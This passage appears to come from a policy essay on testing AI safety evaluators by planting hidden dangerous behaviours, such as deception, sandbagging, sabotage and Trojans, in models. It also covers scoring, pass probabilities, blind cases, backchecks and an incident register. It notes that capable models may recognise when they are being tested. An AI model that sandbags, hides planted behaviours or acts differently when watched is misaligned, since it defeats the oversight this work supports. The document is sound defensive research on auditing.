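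It is hard to be sure that a model is clean. TrojAI's detectors often raised false alarms because ordinary models had natural weaknesses that looked like Trojans. If an evaluator reports something unexpected in a supposedly clean model, the organiser should ask for a demonstration that others can repeat. If the problem is real, the organiser should credit the evaluator and remove that model from the false alarm count.

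### Scoring the answers

For each model, the evaluator would give one verdict, a description of the behaviour, and the probability that the model has a dangerous behaviour. To count as a catch, the description would have to match an answer key that the organiser wrote before the test. Judges would compare the two without knowing which evaluator wrote the description. This test would be much stricter than AuditBench, where the searcher got ten guesses.

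An "inconclusive" verdict would count as a miss in the detection rate, because a developer who gets that answer still doesn't know about the danger. The organiser should also publish the number of inconclusive verdicts, since admitting doubt is better than giving false reassurance. The probabilities help to distinguish skill from caution, because they show how well an evaluator separates the two kinds of case, however readily that evaluator raises an alarm. Scurich and Albright recommend collecting confidence ratings from firearms examiners for the same reason.

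Suppose the test has 18 models with planted behaviours, and an evaluator must catch at least 13 of them.

| True detection rate | Chance of catching at least 13 of 18 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 60% | 21% |
| 70% | 53% |
| 80% | 87% |
| 90% | 99% |

Evaluators that catch 80% are therefore about 18 times as likely to pass as those that catch half, compared with 1.5 times for the invented certificate in the first section. But the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate of an evaluator that catches exactly 13 runs from about 47% to 90%, so it would be silly to rank it below one that catches 14.

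These figures assume that the 18 cases are independent. If they instead came in six groups of three, and anyone who caught one model in a group caught all three, an evaluator would need to succeed on at least five of the six groups. An evaluator that catches half would pass 11% of the time, and one that catches 80% would pass 66% of the time, only six times as often. The test would therefore be much better if the 18 cases were based on different ideas rather than a few repeated ones.

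Suppose the organiser also adds 12 clean models and allows no more than two false alarms. An evaluator that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would meet this limit 89% of the time, compared with 8% for one that wrongly flags 40%. An evaluator that catches 80% of planted behaviours and wrongly flags 10% of clean models would pass both parts of the test 77% of the time.

Failing almost a quarter of such good evaluators seems harsh. If the organiser let them try once more with new models, about 95% would pass within two attempts. An evaluator that catches only half of the behaviours, with the same false alarm rate, would have about an 8% chance of doing so. With unlimited attempts, nearly every evaluator would eventually pass, so the organiser should publish every result, including the failures.

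### Cost, age and a small field

The team in the sandbagging experiment initially had 160 person-hours for five models, or 32 each. At that rate, 30 models would take 960 person-hours, or six weeks for a team of four. The auditors looking for sabotaged research had only 90 minutes per project, so 30 projects would take about 45 hours.

The longer test would be a serious burden for a small nonprofit, so whoever wants the results should pay for the evaluator's time. The organiser could also offer separate tests for different skills, so that an evaluator that only looks for deception doesn't have to show it can find sabotage. Building the models also costs money, but all the evaluators in a round can use the same ones.

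Test results will also go out of date. The TrojAI report notes that good clean and poisoned models became harder to make as models grew larger. A test that uses weak models may be a poor measure of an evaluator's ability to examine the most capable models, which may be better at recognising when they are being tested. Each result should therefore list the models and kinds of behaviour it covers, and should probably expire after a year.

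Only a few organisations evaluate advanced AI models, so an organiser can't grade them against a large group of their peers. Scurich and Albright distinguish scoring against the truth from scoring against what most participants answered. The firearms test accepted "inconclusive" partly because it was the most common response. The organiser of a planted AI test knows what it planted, so it can score a single evaluator against the truth without comparing it with others.

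### Could the test be blind?

An announced test measures an evaluator's best work. To measure its ordinary work, a developer would have to submit a model with a planted behaviour as though planning to release it. Evaluators could agree in advance to receive such models occasionally, without knowing when.

This programme would depend on help from developers, as Houston's did on help from the police. The developer should not choose the hidden behaviour, because it could pick one that makes its favourite evaluator look good or a strict one look bad. The developer would also have to invent documents and staff answers to go with the model, and an evaluator might notice a mistake as small as the neat handwriting in Houston's programme.

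Blind cases would also accumulate slowly. At Houston's rate of 5%, an evaluator that examines 20 models a year would get one blind case a year, so 18 cases would take 18 years. An announced test is a better way to measure the detection rate, and a few blind cases can then check whether the evaluator is much less careful when no test is announced.

### Backchecks on real models

A backcheck avoids the problem of artificial behaviours because the second evaluator examines a real model. South Korea uses backchecks in its monitoring of drug-resistant infections. *Performance of a quality control center supporting national antimicrobial resistance surveillance* describes how a central laboratory regularly retests a random sample of about 5% of each participating laboratory's samples, and at least five. For AI evaluators the share would have to be higher, because 5% of ten evaluations a year would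 mean one backcheck every two years.

The second evaluator should reach its own verdict before seeing the first. Scurich and Albright cite a study of real firearms cases in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. In Houston, two examiners who worked this way disagreed in eight of 40 cases, then settled all eight by discussion.

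METR's reviews of developers' risk reports are the closest thing in AI to blind backchecks. Anthropic, for example, published one alongside Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). These reviews are a good way to check an argument, but they are not blind because METR can see the developer's conclusion.

Two independent searches can also give a rough estimate of how many problems both missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the first evaluator finds 12 problems in a set of models and the second finds 10, including six that the first also found. The first evaluator caught six of the second's 10, so its detection rate is about 60%, and there are probably about 20 problems in total. Together the two found 16, so both probably missed about four.

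This estimate is too optimistic if both evaluators tend to miss the same problems. If there are another 20 problems that their shared methods cannot detect, the true total is 40 and the first evaluator's detection rate is only 30%. The organiser should therefore choose a second evaluator with different methods where possible, and treat high agreement between evaluators as weaker evidence than a good score on a planted test.

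A disagreement between the two evaluators is fairly easy to settle if one of them found a dangerous behaviour and can show others how to reproduce it. If nobody can reproduce it, the organiser should record the case as unresolved instead of assuming the majority is correct.

### A record to compare with later incidents

The cheapest way to gather outcome evidence is to keep a register of what evaluators concluded. When an evaluation ends, the evaluator would file the model version, the behaviours it looked for, how much access and time it had, its findings, and its estimated probability that each behaviour was present. The register could keep sensitive details sealed, but it should timestamp each entry so that nobody can rewrite a prediction later. After an incident, reviewers would check whether the evaluation covered the behaviour involved and whether the evaluator warned of it.

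Simply counting incidents would penalize evaluators that take the hardest cases. For example, one evaluator might examine 100 risky models, of which 40 are dangerous, and catch 32. Another might examine 100 safer models, of which 10 are dangerous, and catch five. The first is much better at finding dangerous models, since it catches 80% of them and the second catches 50%. Yet it misses eight, while the second misses five.

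The register should therefore count confirmed catches as well as misses, which would give detection rates of 80% and 50%. Many misses will never be discovered. If only half of the misses are, the recorded rates will be about 89% and 67%, which are too high but still in the right order. The order could change if one evaluator's models have far more users, because more people could then notice what that evaluator missed.

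False alarms are harder to count from a register. A developer that takes a warning seriously may fix or withdraw the model, so the lack of an incident doesn't show that the warning was wrong. Planted tests that include clean models avoid this problem.

The register would take years to become useful, because serious incidents are rare and people may discover them late, as happened with the earliest break-in during Irregular's tests. Evaluators would have to start filing findings well before anyone could learn much from them, and cases would have to stay open long after a model's release.
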